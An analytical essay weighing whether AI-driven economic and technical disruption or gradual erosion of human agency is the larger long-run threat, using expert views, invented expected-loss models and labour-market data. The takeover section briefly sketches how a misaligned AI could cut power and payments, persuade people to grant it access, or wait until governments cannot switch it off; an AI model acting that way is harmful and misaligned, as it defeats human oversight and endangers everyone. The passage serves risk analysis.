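# Which Long-Run Threat from AI Is Larger: Disruption of Economic and Technical Systems, or Erosion of Human Agency?

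## The two threats and who fears each

Advanced artificial intelligence could do people lasting harm in at least two ways. It could damage the systems they depend on, such as labour markets, banks, software, power grids and communications. People could also gradually lose the ability to make up their own minds and manage their own affairs, even if those systems keep working well. Researchers, executives and legislators worry about both threats and disagree about which is the larger long-run danger.

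Two invented cases show the contrast. In the first, an attacker uses an AI system to find a flaw in software that most of a region's banks share, and card payments stop for nine days. Shops take cash until the cash machines run out. Five months later, control software at several of the region's grid operators reacts the same way to the same faulty forecast, and four cities lose power. Some people die, many small firms close, and everyone knows that something has gone wrong.

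In the other case, a generation grows up with AI advisers that it likes and trusts. People ask them what to study, whether to leave a partner, what to think about a war and whom to vote for, and they mostly follow the advice, which is usually good. Nothing breaks, and most of these people would call themselves free, but few could give reasons for what they believe without the adviser's help.

The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing versions of both threats when an audience member asked what kept him up at night. He feared that an adversary would use superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to take down the American power grid or break into the financial system. He also described young people who tell ChatGPT everything and conclude, "I'm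 going to do whatever it says." He thought this was common, and that it would be bad even if the advice were better than any human therapist's.

### What the terms mean

Economic disruption is AI-caused damage to employment, income, markets or finance that arrives faster than people and institutions can adjust. A bank that sheds its clerks over thirty years, as they retire, changes the economy but disrupts few lives, but many people would suffer if every bank did it within eighteen months. Technical disruption is AI-caused failure of, or attack on, software, networks, power, payments or other infrastructure. AI may be the attacker's tool or the component that fails. Layoffs can happen without an outage, and engineers can end a blackout before anyone loses a job, so economic and technical disruption need separate evidence. They belong on the same side of the comparison because both take away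 things people notice losing, such as a wage, a working bank card or electric light.

Human agency is people's capacity to form their own beliefs and aims and to act on them with effect, alone and through institutions such as courts, unions and parliaments. The term is unrelated to "AI agents", which are software that carries out tasks with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review guided by more than a hundred experts, uses "agency" more narrowly to mean the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. It uses "authenticity" for whether the values behind those choices are really one's own, and "autonomy" for both together. The wider meaning of agency suits this comparison better, because someone who acts freely and effectively on an opinion that an advertiser planted still has agency in the narrow sense but has lost much of what people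 fear losing.

Erosion of agency is a gradual loss of that capacity, which may continue while people still feel free and well served. This makes it hard to study, because people who hold an opinion that isn't their own are unlikely to report it as they would a payment outage. It also makes the accusation easy to abuse, because a critic can tell any contented user that their contentment proves nothing. Ordinary delegation is different, since a driver who follows a satnav but could still read a map has handed over a task without losing the skill.

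"Long-run" means judged by effects over decades or longer, no matter how soon the cause arrives. A harm that begins next year is a long-run harm if people are still living with it in 2070.

The time period chosen can reverse a judgment about harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, past waves of automation brought significant hardship for displaced workers but, in the longer term, strong real wage gains for many workers. That looks like a loss over five years and a gain over fifty, though the people who lose are not always the ones who gain. The report also describes the view of other economists, who think that AI able to outdo people at nearly all tasks could eventually greatly reduce wages and employment. If they are right, the economic harm looks worse over the longer period. A nine-day payment outage barely matters over fifty years unless it recurs or causes permanent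 damage. But slow harms do not necessarily last either. The grandchildren of the generation with the advisers might relearn independent judgment quite quickly, though whether they could is an empirical question.

### Who puts which threat first

In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg argued that conversational AI threatens "epistemic agency", a person's control over their own beliefs. Rosenberg, who built early augmented-reality systems and later founded the company Unanimous AI, has made this case for years. He worries most about a chatbot that pursues a sponsor's aim in conversation and adjusts its pitch to the user's reactions. He also sees a political threat, because citizens who no longer control their own beliefs are easy targets for propaganda. Philosophers dispute where this sort of persuasion becomes manipulation.

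He also ranked the dangers in a 2023 VentureBeat article, *Why generative AI is more dangerous than you think*, and put interactive, personalised influence first. He called the threat to jobs painful for a period but manageable, since earlier generations had adapted to labour-saving technology. He thought fake articles and videos were a major risk, but also manageable, because watermarks or detection software could identify them. He considered machines with a will of their own a real long-term risk, but not the most urgent one.

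Rosenberg has since become more worried. In *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind* (2026), he sees a "very high risk" that AI will significantly reduce human agency. He expects people to wear AI in glasses, pendants and earbuds that take in what the wearer sees and hears and whisper advice all day. He contrasts these devices with a bicycle, which its rider steers, and argues that nobody can be sure whether the wearer, the AI or the company behind it is in control.

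His case for putting agency first has two weak points. He dismisses job losses by appeal to history, but economists disagree about whether that history will repeat itself. He also writes about the next four to seven years, not the long run. His proposed remedies include a ban on AI agents that adapt in real time to talk people into things they never asked for help with. If governments adopted such a ban and it worked, the harm he describes might be severe but short, so his argument gives more reason to think the threat is urgent than to think it is permanent.

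Nir Eisikovits, the philosopher who founded the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, ranks the threats similarly, but his argument doesn't depend on a sponsor or manipulator. In a 2023 essay, Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, he argued that the danger is existential in a philosophical sense, because AI can wear away abilities that people consider essential to being human. As people let software decide whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, they get less practice at making such judgments, and he expects them to get worse at it. In an interview for CommonWealth Beacon's *The promise and pitfalls of relying on artificial intelligence*, he compared judgment to a muscle: "use it or lose it". He also argued in the essay that recommendation engines crowd out the chance discoveries people value, and that students who stop writing essays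 lose training in critical thought.

This threat differs from Rosenberg's and needs different remedies. A law against covert persuasion would do nothing about it, because people have, if anything, more reason to stop practising when an adviser is honest and gives excellent advice.

Eisikovits's reasons for setting aside catastrophic disruption have weakened since 2023. He argued that AI at the time performed specific tasks, could not plan the steps towards a large goal and had too little access to critical infrastructure. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. His argument about lost judgment still holds, since more capable systems give people more reason to defer to them.

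Altman gave the bankers an older reply to that argument. Mathematics teachers once expected the pocket calculator to end their subject, he told them, but schools went on to teach more advanced material. Perhaps AI will free people for harder thinking in the same way. But at the same Federal Reserve event, Altman also conceded that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, curricula had changed less than he had hoped and schools were still setting take-home essays. The precedent seems to hold where someone redesigns the work around the new tool, though arithmetic is a much narrower task to hand over than judgment.

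In *The Essays*, a 2026 collection from the research centre Imagining the Digital Future, experts also worry less that AI will seize control than that people will gladly give it up because life becomes easier. One of them calls the result "happy addiction". Lior Zalmanson, writing for the same centre, expects personal AI agents to become the main lens through which people see the world by 2035. He also thinks that professionals who supervise AI will slowly lose the expertise that qualified them to do so. These individual forecasts show that others share the worry, but not how likely it is to come true.

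*Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues nearly the reverse. Hazra and colleagues say AI safety research concentrates on filtering harmful content, preventing manipulation and heading off extreme risks, and neglects people's livelihoods. They expect automation to advance faster than society can adapt. In their account, the gains go mostly to owners of capital and a few dominant firms, workers lose bargaining power, and writers and artists have to compete with models trained on their own work. The paper won an outstanding position paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues.

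They respond to the objection that AI safety should deal only with catastrophes because the stakes are highest. Part of their answer is that a catastrophe can build up gradually, since slow damage to economic structures may polarise and destabilise a society until it breaks down. They add that people are poor judges of long-term catastrophic risk, but that is also a reason to doubt forecasts of what automation will do to society over decades.

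Hazra and colleagues suggest that the most serious near-term danger could be workers' loss of "human agency and economic dignity". They see a job as one of the places where people have agency, and they cite the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in it. A lost livelihood is then both an economic disruption and a loss of agency, so their paper doesn't quite serve as a case for economic disruption over agency to set against Rosenberg. Their complaint about neglect bears on where effort should go, but leaves open which threat is larger. A small problem that nobody is working on may deserve the next researcher more than a large one that hundreds already study.

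### Why AI takeover does not settle the comparison

Many people who fear advanced AI fear a third threat, that a misaligned AI will take over. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* quotes a definition of misaligned systems as those with goals that conflict with the intentions of their developers, their users or society more broadly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems among the catastrophic risks, which could have widespread, severe and difficult-to-reverse consequences. Experts differ greatly on how likely loss of control is.

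Takeover is a third danger because it could happen through either disruption or the erosion of agency. A hostile system might cut power and payments to break resistance, or it might persuade people to give it access or wait until governments relied on it too heavily to switch it off. Counting human extinction under either threat would make that threat the larger one, regardless of how much harm blackouts or AI advisers might do. It is better to weigh takeover separately and ask whether each threat makes it more likely.

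*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first to dominate everyone else. Another, the extinction doctrine, ranges from a sudden coup by a single system to a slow ceding of control as AI systems replace people in economic, political and social roles. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many human tasks without ending civilisation, and the paper discusses both unemployment and manipulation under this heading. Most of this comparison therefore falls within the replacement doctrine, but the slow loss of control in the extinction doctrine would look a lot like erosion of agency to the people living through it.

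A workable test for telling erosion of agency from takeover is whether the AI has aims of its own that conflict with people's. By that test, Altman's third fear, after attack and loss of control, counts as erosion. He imagined an American president who cannot do better than follow the model's recommendation and cannot understand it either. He said that deferring might be right every time, yet society would still have moved much of its decision-making into a system it does not fully understand, "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". If the same system had hidden aims, the case would be a takeover. The two might be hard to tell apart from outside until late.

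### What a ranking needs

Ranking disruption against erosion requires a measure of size, evidence on each threat, and an account of how the two interact. Some AI developers use risk matrices, which plot how likely a harm is against how much impact it would have. These matrices have no separate axis for how long the harm lasts, yet duration is largely what distinguishes a nine-day outage from a generation dependent on AI.

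Evidence has to be tied to a threat model, an account of what would cause the harm, the steps it would follow, who would be hurt and how badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on AI risks as uneven, robust for software vulnerabilities and AI-generated media but dependent on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that may arise from future capabilities. A well-documented threat can look larger simply because its harms have been measured. The two threats may also interact, so their harms may not simply add up. A blackout does more damage where nobody remembers how to run the grid by hand, and a worker who has lost an income may have less power to refuse whatever system comes with the next job.

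## What makes one threat larger than another

A threat is larger than another if it would do more harm in expectation, counting everyone it hurts and for how long. It is more urgent if waiting a year to act would allow more harm, and more worth working on if the next researcher or the next million pounds would prevent more harm. These three judgments often differ. If criminals are already using a software flaw to empty bank accounts, the flaw is urgent even when the sums are modest. A slow loss of independent judgment could do far more harm and still leave governments ten years to prepare. Rosenberg's warning mostly concerns urgency, and Hazra and colleagues' complaint about neglect concerns where effort goes, so neither settles which threat is larger.

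### Scope, severity and permanence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described each risk by its scope (how many people it endangers), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them), and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks fill the remaining cell, global and terminal.

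Most blackouts, bank failures and waves of layoffs count as endurable on this grid. So does erosion of agency, since the people it affects stay alive and may even be content. A worldwide payments crisis and a worldwide loss of independent judgment would therefore fall in the same cell as ozone depletion, even if the crisis ended within a month and the loss of judgment lasted for centuries.

Bostrom later included time in his measure of scope. In his 2012 version, which Grey and Segerie (2025) reproduce in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, scope runs from one person to almost all future generations, and severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. This distinguishes the two cases, but anyone who scores scope this way and then multiplies by duration counts duration twice. Using "imperceptible" as a level of severity is also a problem, because a loss of agency can be hard to notice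 and still be serious. A fair comparison has to score severity separately from visibility.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks from other risks by the permanence of the damage. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. That could happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. He excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if people could eventually recover from them.

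A financial collapse that ruined a decade would fail this test. Erosion of agency could pass it, but only if it were permanent and left little of value. Many people would see real value in a healthy, prosperous and rather passive society.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, avoid that dispute by treating permanent disempowerment as a separate category. They define it as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and of any realistic means of regaining it, which they say could happen even while people survive and prosper. Delegation alone doesn't qualify, because people who have handed decisions to AI may still be able to overrule it, replace it or reform the institutions that use it. The relevant evidence is therefore whether people can still do these things.

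Some forms of both disruption and erosion may be recoverable. Grey and Segerie call a harm catastrophic, rather than existential, if it affects roughly a tenth or more of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. They put mass unemployment and crippling cyberattacks in this category, along with the failure of democratic institutions under AI-powered disinformation. They reserve the existential category for outcomes such as permanent disempowerment, extinction and an unremovable totalitarian regime.

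A pass-or-fail test also doesn't help us weigh lasting harms that fall short of its threshold. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of governments that could remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government. Doing so would increase authoritarian control and reduce diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Someone who cared only about existential risk would form the world government, even though it gives up 5% of the future's value for certain to save an expected 1%. A moderate but permanent loss of agency could resemble that 5% loss. Ord's category identifies the worst outcomes well, but ranking these two threats requires a measure that also counts less severe ones.

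### Expected loss, with an invented example

Expected loss measures the size of a threat by combining the probability of a harm, p, with its severity, s, and its recovery rate, r, which is the share of the remaining harm that people undo each year. Severity is the fraction of what makes a year worth living that the population as a whole loses, so it already includes the number of people affected. If 60% of people lose half of what they value in a year, s is 0.3, and if everyone loses a tenth, s is 0.1.

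A harm that starts at severity s and heals at rate r has severity s × e^(−rt) after t years, where e is a constant of about 2.718. Adding up the years from the start to year T, and multiplying by the probability that the harm happens at all, gives the expected loss over that period:

p × s × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

As T grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so over unlimited time the expected loss is simply:

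p × s / r

Halving the recovery rate doubles the loss, as doubling the probability does. But probability can't exceed 1, and neither can severity on this scale, while the recovery rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. Persistence can therefore affect the comparison much more than the other criteria can.

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the formula works. Suppose disruption has a probability of 0.2, a severity of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1 a year, so that half the damage is gone after about seven years. Its expected loss over unlimited time is 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.6, or about seven months of everything people value. Suppose erosion of agency is less likely and less severe, with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.1, but recovery is much slower, at 0.002 a year. Half the damage then remains after nearly 350 years, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 / 0.002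 = 2.5, about four times that of disruption.

If people recover their agency ten times faster, at a rate of 0.02, and nothing else changes, the erosion loss falls to 0.25 and disruption becomes the larger threat. The two threats are equally large at a recovery rate of about 0.0083, which corresponds to a half-life of about 83 years.

| Period counted | Disruption (r = 0.1) | Slow-healing erosion (r = 0.002) | Faster-healing erosion (r = 0.02) |
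|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.236 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 50 years | 0.596 | 0.238 | 0.158 |
| 100 years | 0.600 | 0.453 | 0.216 |
| 200 years | 0.600 | 0.824 | 0.245 |
| Unlimited | 0.600 | 2.500 | 0.250 |

Over five years, disruption looks nearly ten times larger than erosion, whichever recovery rate applies to erosion. It is still much larger after fifty years, and erosion with slow recovery overtakes it only after about 137. Even if people never recovered any agency, erosion would take 120 years to overtake disruption, because disruption starts with an expected severity twelve times as high. On these numbers, anyone who ranks erosion first has to care about people born in the next century and beyond. A higher probability or severity for erosion would make it overtake disruption sooner.

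The formula also covers only one disruption, but attacks and crashes can recur. If each decade brought an independent 20% chance of the same disruption, the expected loss over five decades would be 3.0, more than the 2.5 for slow-healing erosion, though societies might repair the weakness after the first disaster. The formula also starts each harm at full strength, although erosion of agency would build up over years. It keeps the recovery rate constant too, but real recovery might be easy while some people still remember how to do without the AI, and much harder once they have died.

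### Probability and detection

Estimates of p rest on very different kinds of evidence for the two threats. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord explained that measuring a probability of about 1% properly might take a thousand trials and at least ten cases of the outcome. Engineers can come close to that for routine software failures, but nobody can observe a thousand societies that adopted AI advisers. Ord instead uses evidential probabilities, the best judgments the available evidence supports, though he concedes that this invites overreaction.

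A long causal chain should also lower the estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route to permanent disempowerment in which AI systems take over important authority, people's agency erodes as a result, and the realistic ways of restoring it then disappear. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. If a scenario has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 6% chance. The same reasoning applies to disruption. A flaw in banking software becomes a national payments crisis only if attackers find it, enough banks share it and the backups fail too.

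Ease of detection affects the size of a threat mainly by changing how long the harm lasts. Ord told Fitch that political mistakes can build the will for change, because people see how bad things have become and want better. A failed card terminal makes people want a fix within minutes. But if nobody notices an erosion of agency for seventy years, and it then heals at the faster rate of 0.02, the unnoticed years add 0.35 to the expected loss of 0.25 under the invented figures. That is just enough to match the expected loss from disruption. Poor detection also makes the estimates themselves less certain.

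### Which threat deserves the effort

Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can make it significantly more or less probable. That is a sensible rule for choosing what to work on, but it mixes the size of a threat with people's power over it. A disaster that nobody could prevent counts as less serious under this rule than a preventable one that is equally likely and equally harmful.

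*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) provides a clearer way to separate the two. It measures how much difference an event makes to some feature of the world by multiplying three factors. Significance is the feature's average value or harm per unit of time, persistence is how long the feature lasts, and contingency is how far it depends on the event rather than coming about anyway.

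In the paper's arithmetic example, a feature is present for four successive periods after an event and contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value. It would have been present in the second and third periods anyway, so the event adds only the first and fourth. Persistence is four periods, and contingency is one half because the event adds two of the four. Significance is the average value of the added periods, which is 4.5 units. Multiplying the three gives 9, the total value of the two added periods (1 + 8).

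An alternative version in the same paper makes probability a separate factor. Expected loss is then probability times significance times persistence. Persistence works as a multiplier because a harm that fades at rate r does as much total damage as one that stays at full strength for 1/r years. The formula omits contingency, the share of the harm that would not have happened without AI. If three quarters of the erosion in the invented example would have happened anyway, perhaps through social media, AI is responsible for 0.625 of the 2.5, and erosion's lead over disruption almost disappears. Disruption needs the same correction, since recessions and outages also happen without AI. The calculation is harder when one threat helps cause the other, because the same harm then depends on both.

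For decisions about where to direct effort, MacAskill and colleagues connect their framework to a widely used one based on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the value of making progress on a problem, tractability is how easy progress is, and neglectedness is how little work people are already doing on it. They add that neglectedness is a reason to choose a problem only when returns diminish, with the first people to work on it solving the easiest parts. If every extra researcher achieved as much as the one before, the number of people already working on a problem would not affect the choice.

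A smaller threat can easily deserve more effort if it is easier to reduce. The faster-healing erosion has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.6 for disruption. One programme might make disruption a tenth less likely, which would prevent an expected loss of 0.06. Another programme with the same cost might teach people to work without AI and double the rate at which they recover their agency, which would prevent 0.125. The second programme would prevent about twice as much loss, even though erosion is less than half as large a threat.

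### Can deaths, money and autonomy share a scale?

All these sums assume that 0.3 of one kind of loss is three times as bad as 0.1 of another. A blackout kills people and closes firms, whereas AI advisers might leave everyone alive and richer but less able to think for themselves. There may be no correct number of lost jobs that equals a lost habit of independent judgment. Experts who score both threats on one severity scale also have to convert one kind of loss into the other, even if they don't explain how. *Democratising Risk* argues more broadly that abstract definitions and tools in existential risk research can hide moral assumptions that influence which risks researchers put first. It recommends a wider range of approaches and public deliberation.

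Sometimes we can rank threats without converting one kind of loss into another. If one threat would kill more people, cost more money and take away more agency than another, with at least equal probability and for at least as long, it is larger however we weigh those losses. The two threats here probably can't be ranked this way, because disruption seems likely to take more lives and income, while erosion by definition takes away agency. We could still rank them if mass unemployment turned out to remove more agency than AI advisers do, and for longer. Hazra and colleagues view jobs as a place where people have agency, which makes this possible, but they don't show that it's true.

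Another way to avoid conversion is to set a threshold that no one may cross. Someone might hold that no gain in income could justify leaving people permanently unable to take back control of their institutions. Any threat that could lead to that outcome would then rank above any threat that couldn't. This approach works well when outcomes are certain but less well when they are uncertain, because almost any policy carries some small chance of crossing the threshold. If every such chance counts, avoiding them will override all other considerations. Counting only chances above some level would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose the level.

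When losses must be converted to a common scale, it helps to calculate how wrong the conversion could be before the ranking changes. With the slow recovery rate, erosion ranks above disruption as long as its severity is above 0.024, about a quarter of the figure in the example. People who disagree about whether the right number is 0.05 or 0.2 can still agree on the ranking. With the faster recovery rate, the severity of erosion would have to be above 0.24 for it to rank above disruption, and far fewer people would accept that. The calculation shows which disagreements about the scale affect the ranking, though it doesn't prove that the losses share a scale.

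### Guessed recovery rates and the distant future

Changing the recovery rate from 0.002 to 0.02 reversed the ranking, but nobody can measure that rate for a harm that has barely begun. Forecasting it is also difficult. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* reviews evidence that experts on politics and economics often do little better than chance and that accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. He knows of no substantial set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that anyone could check. Even after a harm occurs, it may take a long time to tell whether it is permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks permanent, where an observer just afterward could not be certain that it was.

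Uncertainty about r still matters after averaging, because the loss depends on 1/r and the slow cases therefore dominate the average. If erosion has a one-in-six chance of healing at the slow rate and otherwise heals at the faster one, its expected loss is about 0.63, slightly above that of disruption, even though erosion would probably turn out to be the smaller threat. If there is instead a one-in-a-thousand chance that half the harm remains after 69,000 years, the expected loss rises to 0.75, and two thirds of it comes from that unlikely case. Tarsney calls such reliance on tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes "Pascalian", and finds that on some plausible assumptions the case for putting the far future first depends heavily on it.

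One reply is to ask only whether the rate is above or below the break-even point, without estimating it exactly. In the invented example, that means asking whether more than half the lost agency would still be missing after 83 years. This is hard to answer, but historians could at least look at how long societies took to regain literacy or self-government after losing them.

A claim that AI would erode human agency for centuries is more credible if it explains what would cause lock-in, where people can no longer change their situation even if they want to. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill suggests several mechanisms that could make effects extremely persistent, including institutions that advanced AI enforces and a global concentration of power, though he says he isn't very confident that they will arise. Habit and convenience look like weaker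 mechanisms, since every generation of children starts without them.

Many people would also discount harms in the distant future. If d is the discount rate, the expected loss over unlimited time becomes p × s / (r + d), so discounting has the same effect as faster recovery. A small discount rate reverses the order in the example. The two threats tie at about 0.7% a year, and at 1% the expected loss from disruption is larger, at 0.55 compared with 0.42.

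Whether that is reasonable depends on what the discount is for. Ord told Fitch that future people count no less than people alive now, which rules out discounting their losses merely because they come later. But Tarsney notes that later events can wipe out the difference an earlier change made, and that this possibility acts like a discount rate. After a revolution or a devastating war, for example, it might no longer matter whether people's great-grandparents relied on AI advisers. One such upheaval every 145 years, on average, would be enough to produce the tie, even for someone who gives future people full weight. But if the estimate of r already allows for upheavals, adding a discount for them counts them twice.

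### Whether agency matters for itself

The severity of erosion depends on why people value agency. MacAskill and colleagues note that something can be valuable in itself or because it promotes other valuable things, such as human welfare. For someone who cares only about welfare, the generation with trusted AI advisers loses nothing as long as the advice is good and everyone is happy. It loses something if the advice is wrong and nobody can tell, if a company or government abuses its position, or if life comes to feel pointless. Grey and Segerie use the term "ikigai risks", after a Japanese word for life's purpose, for futures where people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of meaning.

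Someone who values agency for itself thinks the generation has lost something even if none of this ever happens. Suppose this person puts the severity of slow-healing erosion at 0.1, and the person who cares only about welfare puts it at 0.01. Their expected losses from erosion are then 2.5 and 0.25, compared with 0.6 for disruption, so they disagree about which threat is larger even though they agree on every fact about what AI does to people. Surveys that found users of AI advisers happy would lower the welfare-only estimate further and hardly affect the other.

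A person can value agency for itself and still rank disruption as the larger threat. They might think agency matters much less than survival or freedom from poverty, and give erosion a severity of 0.02, just too low for it to overtake disruption. Erosion can also matter to someone who cares only about welfare, since people who can no longer notice and correct mistakes may suffer more from the next disaster. Greaves describes existential catastrophes as generally involving a massive drop in total welfare, but allows that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could in principle count.

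Averaging the severities from the two views makes sense only if a unit of loss means the same on both. If it does, someone who can't decide between the views might weight them equally and get 0.055, which puts erosion ahead by about 1.4 to 0.6. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several ways to compare value across moral theories, such as making every theory agree on the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes, but finds no consensus on which is correct or on whether such comparisons mean anything. It is safer to report 2.5 and 0.25 separately, each with the view of agency it assumes.

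## Economic disruption: mechanisms, evidence and how long it lasts

Labour-saving machines have put people out of work for more than two centuries, and most economies have recovered. Job losses from AI would therefore be a long-run threat only if something stopped the usual recovery.

### From automated tasks to a weaker economy

AI usually takes over some of a job's tasks before it can do the rest. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French treasury, describes two opposing effects. AI could replace workers whose tasks it can do, but it could also make workers more productive and so increase demand for them. Suppose AI lets a translator produce three times as many pages. Agencies will need more translators if cheaper translation brings in four times the orders, but fewer if it only doubles them.

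Demand for labour falls across the economy if AI takes over tasks faster than new tasks for people appear. Income then moves from wages to the owners of software, chips and data centres. Owners tend to spend less of each extra pound than workers do, so businesses lose sales unless the owners invest the money or the government makes up the difference. Tax revenue can fall too. Suppose a government collects 35% of wages and 15% of profits. If wages drop from 60% to 40% of national income, its revenue drops from 27% to 23% of national income, just as more people need help.

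A small model shows which of these steps could do lasting damage. Assume that every task earns the same income, which goes either to the people who do it or to the owner of the machine that does. Let h be the share of tasks that people do, which is then also labour's share of income. Each year machines take over a fraction a of people's tasks. New tasks also appear, equal to a fraction n of all existing tasks, and people do a share q of the new ones. The yearly change in h is:

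n(q − h) − ah

and h eventually settles at:

qn / (a + n)

With invented figures of 1% for a, 2% for n and 1 for q, people end up doing two thirds of all tasks. If a burst of automation cuts their share to half, new tasks slowly restore it, reversing half the loss in about 23 years. If machines instead keep taking over 10% of people's tasks every year, people's share settles at a sixth. If machines also do every new task from the start, q is zero and people's share falls towards zero, however slowly automation proceeds.

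A painful transition therefore becomes lasting harm when displaced people can no longer find new tasks that they do better or more cheaply than machines. Governments can respond to layoffs, weak demand and lost revenue by borrowing, spending and changing tax rates. Labour's share of income can also fall without reducing workers' total income. If it fell from two thirds to a sixth while output quadrupled, workers as a group would earn as much as before. The model may also be too pessimistic, because people often spend less on things machines have made cheap and more on what other people still do for them.

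### Young workers and the hiring slowdown

US payroll records to mid-2026 show no sign of mass job losses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

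Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is now 19% below the level it would have reached with the same growth as the others, and this gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

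This effect is still small for the economy as a whole. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations in 2022. The missing jobs come to roughly 1% of the total.

Firms have reduced young people's employment mainly by hiring fewer of them, rather than by dismissing them. Since 2022, young workers in the American jobs most exposed to AI have become less likely to leave or lose them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the employment gap to hiring. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published in October 2026, found a similar pattern. The bank and the business school HEC Paris combined administrative records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of how firms use AI. After November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by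 28% in the most exposed occupations, or about 75,000 hires a year, and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The difference between the two groups of occupations is smaller for older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

But departures from permanent jobs also fell among the young, by 23% in the most exposed French occupations and 6% in the least exposed. A firm that hires fewer people can stay the same size if fewer leave. Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The French figures show that the labour market is harder to enter, but not whether it has fewer jobs.

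Losing entry-level jobs now could still do damage decades later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge people gain through practice and mentoring. This would explain why experienced workers have been safer so far. It would also mean that firms are saving money by not training the people who would have become their experienced workers in the 2040s. Each firm has a reason to leave training to others, so the shortage of experienced workers might not correct itself quickly.

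### How much of this is AI's doing?

Some of the best evidence that AI plays a part comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate uses that replace human work from uses that assist it. They found that employment among the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to AI, but found no such decline where people mostly used it as an assistant. High interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. Even so, they describe their results as correlations and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

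Differences in education make it hard to tell how much AI has reduced young people's employment. Among firms with records going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. In a second sample, of firms with records from 2021, the same adjustment reduces it from 19 points to 6, and a difference of 6 points could easily be due to chance. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may hurt graduates in particular because it can do what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

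Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it is too early to blame AI because the jobs most exposed to it are often jobs that people can do from home. Firms might hesitate to hire beginners who would work without colleagues nearby. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of home working, and the 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. In these data, remote work may explain some of the gap, but not most of it. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also reject AI as the explanation, in response to an earlier version of the Stanford results that put the decline at 16%.

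*You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses administrative records to compare industries within states. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Since these records cover more than one payroll company's clients, the pattern in the ADP data is unlikely to be specific to ADP's customers. However, the timing is hard to explain simply by AI replacing young workers, because hiring dropped immediately and few firms could have rebuilt entry-level work around a chatbot in the winter of 2022. Employers may have held back because of what they expected AI to do, or something else may have started the fall.

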